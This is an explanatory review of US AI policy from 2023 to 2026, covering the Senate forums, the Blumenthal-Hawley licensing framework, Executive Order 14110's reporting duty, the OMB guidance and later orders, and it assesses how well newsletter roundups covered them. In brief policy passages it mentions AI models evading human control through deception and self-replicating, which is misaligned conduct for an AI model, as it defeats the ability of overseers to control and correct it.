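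Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that artificial general intelligence (usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would end in disaster or go well. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme AI risk, gave a p(doom) in the double digits. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk in the same range as other unproven risks, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

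Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had signed the pause letter, rejected the question. He said people would decide the outcome, so it made no sense to forecast it like the weather. He also said the guests who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with money at stake. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Without a public transcript, nobody outside the room can check Russell's count.

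This was the Senate's most direct discussion of extinction risk that year, but the roundups didn't cover it, mainly because the November roundup had come out five days earlier. In the year-in-review, Hart and colleagues wrote only that the forums had continued through December.

### What Blumenthal and Hawley proposed

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal's office published their one-page framework as an outline for a "U.S. AI Act". In the September roundup, Patlan and colleagues correctly named its five parts in one sentence but didn't explain how the licensing would work.

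Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. A company with a successor to GPT-4 would first have to register and file information about the model, then maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit the company before granting a license, and it might share enforcement with state attorneys general. The body's staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

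The outline doesn't specify which activities would require a license. At the September 12 hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether a company would need one to train a model, sell access to it or use it in a product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the license should mostly cover deployment. He compared a new model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline can fly it. Under this approach, OpenAI would need a license before offering a new GPT model, but Microsoft would not need another to put the model into Office. Smith added that developers might also have to tell the authority when a training run began and ended.

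Ossoff also asked where to draw the line between models that need a license and those that don't. A law could cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given time, but older models would then no longer be covered once better ones appeared, even if the older ones were still dangerous. It could instead cover every model above a fixed level of capability, but it would then apply to more and more developers as the technology became cheaper. Smith gave the example of an academic's small open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create a virus. He admitted he had no settled answer. CSET noted that Congress would need to define the key elements of licensing. The page also doesn't specify what test score would be good enough, whether models already on the market would need a license, or when the body could revoke one.

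The second part deals with liability. The oversight body could act against companies whose AI breaches privacy, violates civil rights or causes other legally recognized harm, and victims could sue them. Congress would directly prohibit some harms, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people. It would also clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI.

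The two senators had proposed this last change in June, in a bill that Patlan and colleagues listed as the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. The legal question is whether a chatbot's answer counts as somebody else's content. At the sixth forum, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that generative AI creates content and so already lacks immunity under Section 230, but that the uncertainty would last until Congress acted. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation compared generative AI to a search engine, which also responds to users with material from other sources. The bill would have denied the companies immunity, but a plaintiff would still have had to prove that the company broke some other law or duty. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent in December 2023, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it.

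The third part would use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. The fourth would require developers to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy, limits and safety, and to give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate the models. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and incidents.

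The last part of the framework would protect consumers and children. People would learn when AI had made a decision about them, especially an unfavorable one, and could ask for a human review. They would also control how AI systems use their personal data. The framework proposes "strict limits" on generative AI for children but doesn't specify an age. At the hearing, Hawley pressed Smith to keep everyone under 18 off Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was open to 13-year-olds. Smith refused to commit, arguing that an eighth grader could use such a tool to learn algebra.

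### Support, objections and a mistaken guest

Patlan and colleagues wrote that Smith and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, "celebrated the blueprint" at the hearing. This is accurate for Smith, who called the framework a strong step and endorsed licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses. Microsoft could afford compliance far more easily than a small competitor. Smith acknowledged this risk when he said that licenses should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could have them.

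Dally was much more guarded. In his opening statement, he said that AI services in high-risk sectors "could be subject to" stricter licensing "when necessary", and he didn't mention the framework. He later told Ossoff that governments could effectively regulate how people use a model, but would struggle to regulate its creation, because developers could move abroad and even a very large model fits on a USB drive. He also warned that if foreign customers couldn't buy American chips, they would buy others, and programmers would start writing their software for those. Nvidia sells the chips, so it had an interest in that argument. The roundup quoted Dally's remark about "keeping a human in the loop", which was his answer to a question about AI escaping human control, a danger he considered science fiction.

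The roundup left out the third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, a Boston University law professor and the only one who did not work for a technology company. Hartzog called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that are necessary but not enough, because companies turn them into box-checking. This is a serious problem for the framework because its licenses would depend largely on such procedures. Hartzog wanted companies to have legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data they use, and he wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He applauded Blumenthal and Hawley for combining several kinds of tools.

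Patlan and colleagues quoted Cruz for the opposing view. He told Bloomberg that he would not support a "heavy-handed" federal regime. He thought members of Congress didn't understand the technology well enough, and he worried about global competition. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, also had doubts, telling the hearing that Congress was not nearly ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose." He preferred small steps, such as his own bill with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz to label AI content.

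The roundup also said that Smith, Altman and Musk attended the subcommittee's hearings. Smith testified in September. Altman testified in May, alongside the scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Musk is not on either witness list, and he was not among the witnesses in July, when the subcommittee heard from Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (Gibson Dunn's *Senate Judiciary Committee Seeks Guidance on Effective AI Regulation*). Patlan and colleagues may have confused the September hearing with Schumer's forum the next day, which Musk did attend.

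### What Congress did next

Blumenthal had hoped for legislation by the end of 2023. In late November, Schumer said that AI bills were months away, "not days, not years", and named elections as one of his highest priorities. After the last forum, he said that drafting would continue in Congress (Fortune (2023)), and Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

The year-in-review's remark that few AI bills had passed may suggest that Congress achieved more than it did. Of the ten AI highlights Hart and colleagues listed, Congress had enacted only the annual defense bill, whose AI provisions included a prize competition for detecting and watermarking AI content. The bipartisan bills on AI in political advertising that Schumer had singled out did not become law before the 2024 election.

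Schumer and his co-hosts published a roadmap in May 2024 that drew on forums with more than 150 participants and covered privacy, elections, intellectual property and the military's access to AI, according to Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024). Its most concrete goal, which resembled the CHIPS Act, was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defense. On most regulatory questions, the senators asked committees to consider legislation, which was roughly Schumer's starting position in June 2023.

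One proposal from the Blumenthal-Hawley framework became law in a narrower form. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz was its lead sponsor, and a ban on one obvious harm could attract senators who would not have voted for a licensing agency.

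Hawley and Blumenthal returned to advanced AI in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. As MacKenzie explains in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit advanced systems to the government for testing before release, and companies that refused would face penalties. The tests would assess whether someone could turn the systems into weapons or whether people could lose control of them. The Energy Department would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules. The bill is narrower than the 2023 framework, but it specifies the dangers to test for, which the framework did not. PYMNTS noted that the bill ran counter to the White House's policy of minimal regulation. A month later, the two senators introduced the GUARD Act to keep minors away from AI companions.

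As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and no federal statute requires a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as the most serious bipartisan attempt at a comprehensive law. They have introduced one part of it as a separate bill, which would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

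The full draft could also override several state laws that impose duties on developers, including three aimed at frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It would leave in place generally applicable state laws and state rules that apply after deployment, such as those on companion chatbots. The draft's approach to the role of the states is nearly the opposite of that of Blumenthal and Hawley, who had wanted to consider letting state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules.

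## August to December 2023: Executive Order 14110 and the guidance that followed

President Biden could act on AI without waiting for Congress, and by August 2023 his staff were drafting what became Executive Order 14110. Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told CyberScoop at a security conference in Las Vegas that the work was "just a completely different process", not only a faster version of the usual one. In the August roundup, Patlan and colleagues repeated the remark as a sign of how seriously the administration took AI regulation. They also reported that Prabhakar and Shalanda Young, the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had told agencies to make AI a top research priority in their 2025 budgets. Neither item gave readers much idea of the order's contents, which outside groups spent the month trying to influence.

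### The campaign for a binding Blueprint

On August 3, the Center for American Progress (2023) and eight other groups, including the Leadership Conference and the NAACP, asked Biden to turn the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into binding policy. Under the Blueprint's five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, not discriminate, and protect people's data. People should also know when a system affects them and how it reaches its decisions, and be able to turn to a human instead.

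The groups wanted these principles to bind federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal grants. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and carry them out within a year, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. In June, the Leadership Conference and the Center for Democracy and Technology had asked the White House to apply the Blueprint through OMB. They now argued that OMB guidance would not be enough without an executive order to support it.

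Patlan and colleagues reported the main request but not the deadlines or the opposition to exemptions. They also made a minor error by putting a phrase about "those receiving federal grants" in quotation marks, although the letter has only "grantees", which means the same thing. The phrase may come from the Center for American Progress's press release, which, like the roundup, called the Blueprint the "centerpiece" of the proposed order.

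A bigger omission was the opposition from business. The August roundup mentioned no objections, although Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) had covered them on August 8. Nine days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U.S. Chamber Warns Mandating AI Bill of Rights Undermines Global Competitiveness* (2023) that the White House had written the Blueprint without involving enough of the people it would affect, and had itself called it a white paper, not government policy. The nine groups described the same drafting process as a year of extensive consultation that included industry.

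In October, 16 Democratic members of Congress took up the groups' request. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2023), gave an example of what a binding Blueprint would change. Agencies would need an independent assessment of the effects of any algorithm they built for their own use, and they would have to require the same assessment from the seller of any algorithm they bought. The signatories wanted similar requirements for state and local governments that receive federal money.

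Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), went much further. Patlan and colleagues summarized its three principles as enforcing existing laws at once, setting clear prohibitions, and making companies prove that their systems are not harmful. The proposed bans covered predictive policing, emotion recognition, and hiring or firing by software alone. On the burden of proof, the three groups pointed to drug approval, where only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market.

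The roundup left out probably the most disruptive proposal, to bar dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI systems. Google, for example, would have had to choose between its cloud business and its models. Most of the framework would have needed new laws, so it had little chance of shaping an executive order.

### How the order worked

Biden signed the order on October 30. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and mostly assigns federal agencies tasks, many with deadlines. The table lists the tasks that matter most here.

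| Subject | Who had to act, and how soon | Effect outside the government |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | NIST, within 270 days: guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming | Guidance that developers could ignore |
| The largest models | Commerce Department, within 90 days: a reporting requirement | Mandatory reports from developers and from owners of large computing clusters |
| Marking AI content | Commerce Department, within 240 days: a report on available methods, with guidance to follow | No duty to mark anything |
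| Workers | Labor Department, within 180 days: best practices for employers | Voluntary |
| Hiring | Labor Department, within a year: guidance on discrimination by AI hiring systems | Guidance for federal contractors |
| Housing | Housing Department, within 180 days: guidance on software that screens tenants | An explanation of existing law |
| Government's own AI | OMB, within 150 days: guidance to agencies | Indirect conditions for companies that sell AI to the government |

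The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators such as the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Biden could only encourage them to use their powers, even though they enforce much of the law that protects consumers from harmful AI.

The provisions on marking AI content were weaker than much of the coverage suggested. The Commerce Department had 240 days to produce its first report and another 180 to write guidance. OMB then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own official content, which put the last deadline in June 2025, 600 days after the order. Fortune (2023) noted that neither Biden nor the order had given much detail about how watermarking would work.

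The order required the Attorney General to coordinate the enforcement of existing laws against discrimination by AI and to report within a year on AI's use in policing, sentencing, bail and prisons. The Labor Department had to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. These provisions directed officials to address real problems but created few new rights.

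In one case, the order used federal money to change behavior outside the government. Because AI might help someone design a dangerous organism, the order told agencies that fund biological research to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a new screening framework. The nine groups had asked for grant conditions based on the Blueprint, but the order did not include them.

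### The duty to report

The order's most direct requirement for AI companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Commerce Department had to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such threats were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

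Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they secured them, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. The first two requirements would give the government information about a model before it was finished.

A model's danger is hard to measure before the model exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a temporary trigger. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers). The order also required reports on any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster just large enough to require a report would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold at full theoretical speed. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40 percent of full speed the same cluster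 would take about a month.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. The Commerce Department could change all these numbers.

The reporting duty did not let the government stop a company from training or releasing a model, however bad the test results were. Until NIST had written its testing guidance, companies could choose whether to test for subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and they only had to hand over results from the tests they ran. The licensing body that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in September would have had far more power.

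Until then, officials had depended on information that companies volunteered. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to compel companies to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rule.

### What readers of the roundups learned

In the October roundup, published three days after the order, Patlan and Lau described NIST's testing standards and the guidance on watermarking, and mentioned provisions on privacy, consumers and workers. They correctly explained that the order built on the voluntary commitments and assigned tasks to dozens of agencies. But they did not mention the reporting duty or the computing threshold. They also left out the civil rights section, although civil rights leaders provided the main reactions.

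The short time before publication may explain the omission, and Patlan and Lau promised more analysis in November. But the November roundup doesn't mention the duty either, nor do the year-in-review and the December roundup. The duty wasn't obscure, since the White House fact sheet listed it first and Fortune mentioned it in an article that was mostly about watermarks. Someone who relied on the roundups would have thought that the order only told agencies to write guidance. Most of the order did that, but it also included a duty that frontier developers had to obey.

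The omission fits the roundups' light coverage of extreme risks earlier in the year, since the duty dealt more directly than any other part of the order with models that might escape human control. It also makes the reactions harder to judge. Senator Ted Cruz said the order "marks a retreat in U.S. leadership" on innovation and international competition. To weigh this complaint, a reader would need to know that the order asked leading companies for paperwork on a handful of very large models. The order also told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, which would help American companies compete.

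Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference called the order "a real step forward" but wanted Congress to pass a law to keep AI from subjecting people to surveillance and stereotyping. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also supported the order and asked for legislation. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order's protection against biased algorithms but wanted more done about harmful police uses of AI. The order's text supports his criticism, since on policing it mostly called for a report and recommendations.

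Industry's objections first appeared in the November roundup, where Patlan and Lau gave them one sentence. NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Software & Information Industry Association were worried about the order's provisions on competition and innovation and about the short time for public comment. Patlan and Lau don't explain why the associations objected to those provisions. But the order encouraged the FTC to consider new rules for fair competition in AI and named dominant firms' control of chips, computing power and data as a risk, so the associations' larger members had reasons to worry.

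The complaint about time is easier to assess, since several agencies had only 90 days to complete complex tasks and OMB allowed about five weeks for comments on its draft guidance. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, supported the order but stressed that its value would depend on how well agencies carried it out.

### The OMB guidance

OMB published its draft guidance on November 1. Patlan and Lau named its three pillars: stronger AI governance, responsible innovation, and management of the risks from government uses of AI. To strengthen governance, each agency would appoint a chief AI officer to coordinate its use of the technology. The roundup reported an estimate that the government would need more than 400 such officers. To support responsible innovation, agencies would remove obstacles such as poor data and a shortage of skilled staff. The order had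 discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

The third pillar finally gave the Blueprint some force. The order required OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, and it named the Blueprint and NIST's framework as sources. Agencies would have to consult the public, check the quality of their data, look for and reduce discrimination, tell people about the AI, monitor it in use, and offer human review of unfavorable decisions. An agency that couldn't meet the requirements in time would have to stop using the system unless it obtained a waiver or an extension. The roundup described this pillar only in general terms, so readers could not see how far the August campaign had succeeded. The campaign had won rules for agencies, but those rules would affect contractors only through what agencies bought, and the guidance did not cover national security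 systems.

*December 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Patlan, 2024) reported that EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center and many other groups had filed comments on OMB's draft guidance by the December 5 deadline. Many wanted stronger minimum practices and worried about national security exceptions and other loopholes. The Leadership Conference (2023) mainly defended the draft, asking OMB not to weaken the principle that agencies must show a system is safe and protects rights before they use it. The roundup doesn't mention any comments from companies that sell AI to the government, which would have been a useful comparison.

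The same roundup contained good evidence that agencies might struggle to comply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 15 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate lists of their own AI uses. An agency can't test an AI system for discrimination if it doesn't know it has the system. The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, ten of which fully agreed. Lau and Patlan didn't connect this finding to the OMB draft, which they covered a few lines later.

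OMB issued the final guidance, memorandum M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the last day the order allowed. The memorandum gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply the minimum practices. The deadline fell 13 months after the order, close to the one-year schedule the nine groups had wanted, and only seven weeks before a new president took office.

### The AI Safety Institute

In London in early November, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute. Its main job was to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities and to write guidance on such tests. The order had assigned much of that work to NIST, which housed the institute. In the November roundup, Patlan and Lau instead described the institute as a body that would help federal agencies develop standards for using AI, which made it sound like part of the OMB effort.

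The December roundup reported the first dispute about the institute. Leaders from both parties on the House science committee wrote to NIST after learning that the institute would work with the RAND Corporation, a research organization. They asked for "merit and transparency" in any funding that went outside NIST. Lau and Patlan added that RAND had reportedly played a large part in drafting the executive order, but didn't say which provisions it had worked on.

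In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make the testing public or cover every frontier company. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still worked with companies on voluntary tests, but with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

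### Revocation and what replaced the order

The most important sentence on AI in the December roundup, in hindsight, reported Donald Trump's promise at a rally to reverse the order, which he claimed promoted censorship. The closest match to that claim in the order is a request for recommendations to agencies on safeguards against discriminatory, misleading or inflammatory output from generative AI. That passage covered the government's own systems and set no rules for what companies' public chatbots could say.

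Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, removing the basis for the reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for an AI action plan. In it, he also ordered a review of every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under the Biden order (Federal Register, 2025).

The OMB guidance continued in a changed form after the order ended, partly because a 2020 law requires OMB to advise agencies on AI. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced the original guidance in April 2025. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and still had to test and monitor systems with serious effects on people and offer human review. The memorandum dropped the separate requirement to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The part of the Blueprint that mattered most to the civil rights groups was therefore binding for about four months.

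*Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* (Cooper, Klapper and colleagues) describes the policy that followed in July 2025. The orders promoted exports of American AI, sped up data center construction, and told agencies to buy language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The last of these used the government's buying power to influence AI companies, as the civil rights groups had wanted Biden to do, but for a very different purpose. The action plan had three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science Committee, 2026). In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

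The administration returned to frontier models in 2026. Defense One (2026) links the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump canceled a signing event planned for May 21 because he feared the draft order would endanger America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a version of the order, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony. CNAS (2026) sees the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's commitment to deregulation with what the newest models can do.

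Under this order, companies may let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the text expressly rules out using the order to create a mandatory license or approval process. Officials decide which models qualify by using classified tests of the models' hacking abilities instead of a fixed computing threshold. These tests measure danger more directly than counting operations does, but they cover only one kind of danger, and officials can run them only on models they have access to. The 2023 order, by contrast, required companies to report large training runs.

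The Congressional Research Service (CRS) describes the change as a shift from AI safety toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that the voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. By December 2026 the federal government still had no general reporting requirement like the one Trump had revoked. But CRS also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such interventions affect companies' compliance.
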